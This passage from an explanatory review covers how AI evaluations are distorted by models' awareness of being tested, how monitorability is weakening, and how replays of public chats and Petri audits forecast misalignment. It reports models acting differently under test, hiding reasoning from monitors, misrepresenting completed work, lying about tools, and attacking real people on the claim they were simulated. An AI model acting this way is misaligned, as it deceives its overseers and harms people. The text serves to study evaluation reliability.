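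Looking like a test can be treated as another cause, present in nearly every artificial input and in few real ones. A minimal pair still works because both versions look equally artificial, so any difference in the model's responses must come from something else. But if a model responds differently to a false premise when the input looks like a test, the two causes interact, and the measured effect of the false premise won't carry over to real use.

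In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved acceptably in a smaller share of tests than of comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test made a large one. True and false descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise obey.

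Newer models may react more strongly. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this wording because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The line also hints at the purpose of the test, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

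Developers could help by reporting how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the audits' results.

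### When models reveal less

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

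凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A test in which nearly every run includes this thought is hard to compare with ordinary use, even though considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it or acting on it. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models.

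Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is a problem for replays too. OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as a statement that the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. If a future model stopped writing such reasoning, the grader would miss these cases both in the replays and after release. The two rates would still match, and the forecast would look accurate even if the true rate had risen. Two of the three measures of evaluation awareness have the same weakness.

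A model's failures in a test can be harmful even when it believes it is being tested. During one of AISI's own security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

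AISI has also tried to make artificial tests less obvious. It simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, building on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often than they did with Petri itself. AISI also ran the simulation with summaries of real tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code. If models are just as suspicious when the task is real, something other than the task must be making them suspect a test.

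### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

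Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the work to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin, but the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000. For each kind of failure, they also ranked the models by their rates on WildChat and in real use, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, although the people in WildChat had been talking to much older models.

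Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for answers that present uncertain information as certain. It seems graders can recognise many failures from the reply alone, but need the reasoning to detect uncertainty that the reply leaves out.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, because the average error of 3.6 covers eight behaviours, including all six of these.

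WildChat has few of the conditions that agents face. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replays can only include combinations of causes found in the original conversations, so even a much larger sample of WildChat would provide little evidence about long tasks with many tools.

### Agreement with an artificial audit

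Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat with Petri. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply with behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores. The two methods ranked these 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973, and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

This is surprising because the two sets of conversations have little in common. Petri's are artificial, run for many turns, and target serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat's are mostly short and ordinary.

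Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also shows up when the stakes are high, so ordinary conversations would provide some evidence about rare and serious failures. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on everyday faults, such as making things up, being too compliant or refusing at the wrong times. Both methods would then measure much the same general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing WildChat with Petri's separate scores for deception or resistance to oversight would help, because agreement there should be weaker if the second explanation is right.

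Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Both methods show a similar trend across release dates, and two tests with nothing in common except better scores for newer models would still rank old and new models in much the same order. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time. Sheahan and Carroll also took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates.

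Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the grader may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader ranked all 15 models in almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a preference shared by both graders.

Even with these doubts, the result is evidence that an artificial test can rank models in nearly the same order as a sample of ordinary conversations. Buyers who only need a ranking may therefore not need private logs. But Petri doesn't isolate causes, because its conversations run over many turns and can combine several pressures, so the result doesn't show that single-cause tests would do as well.
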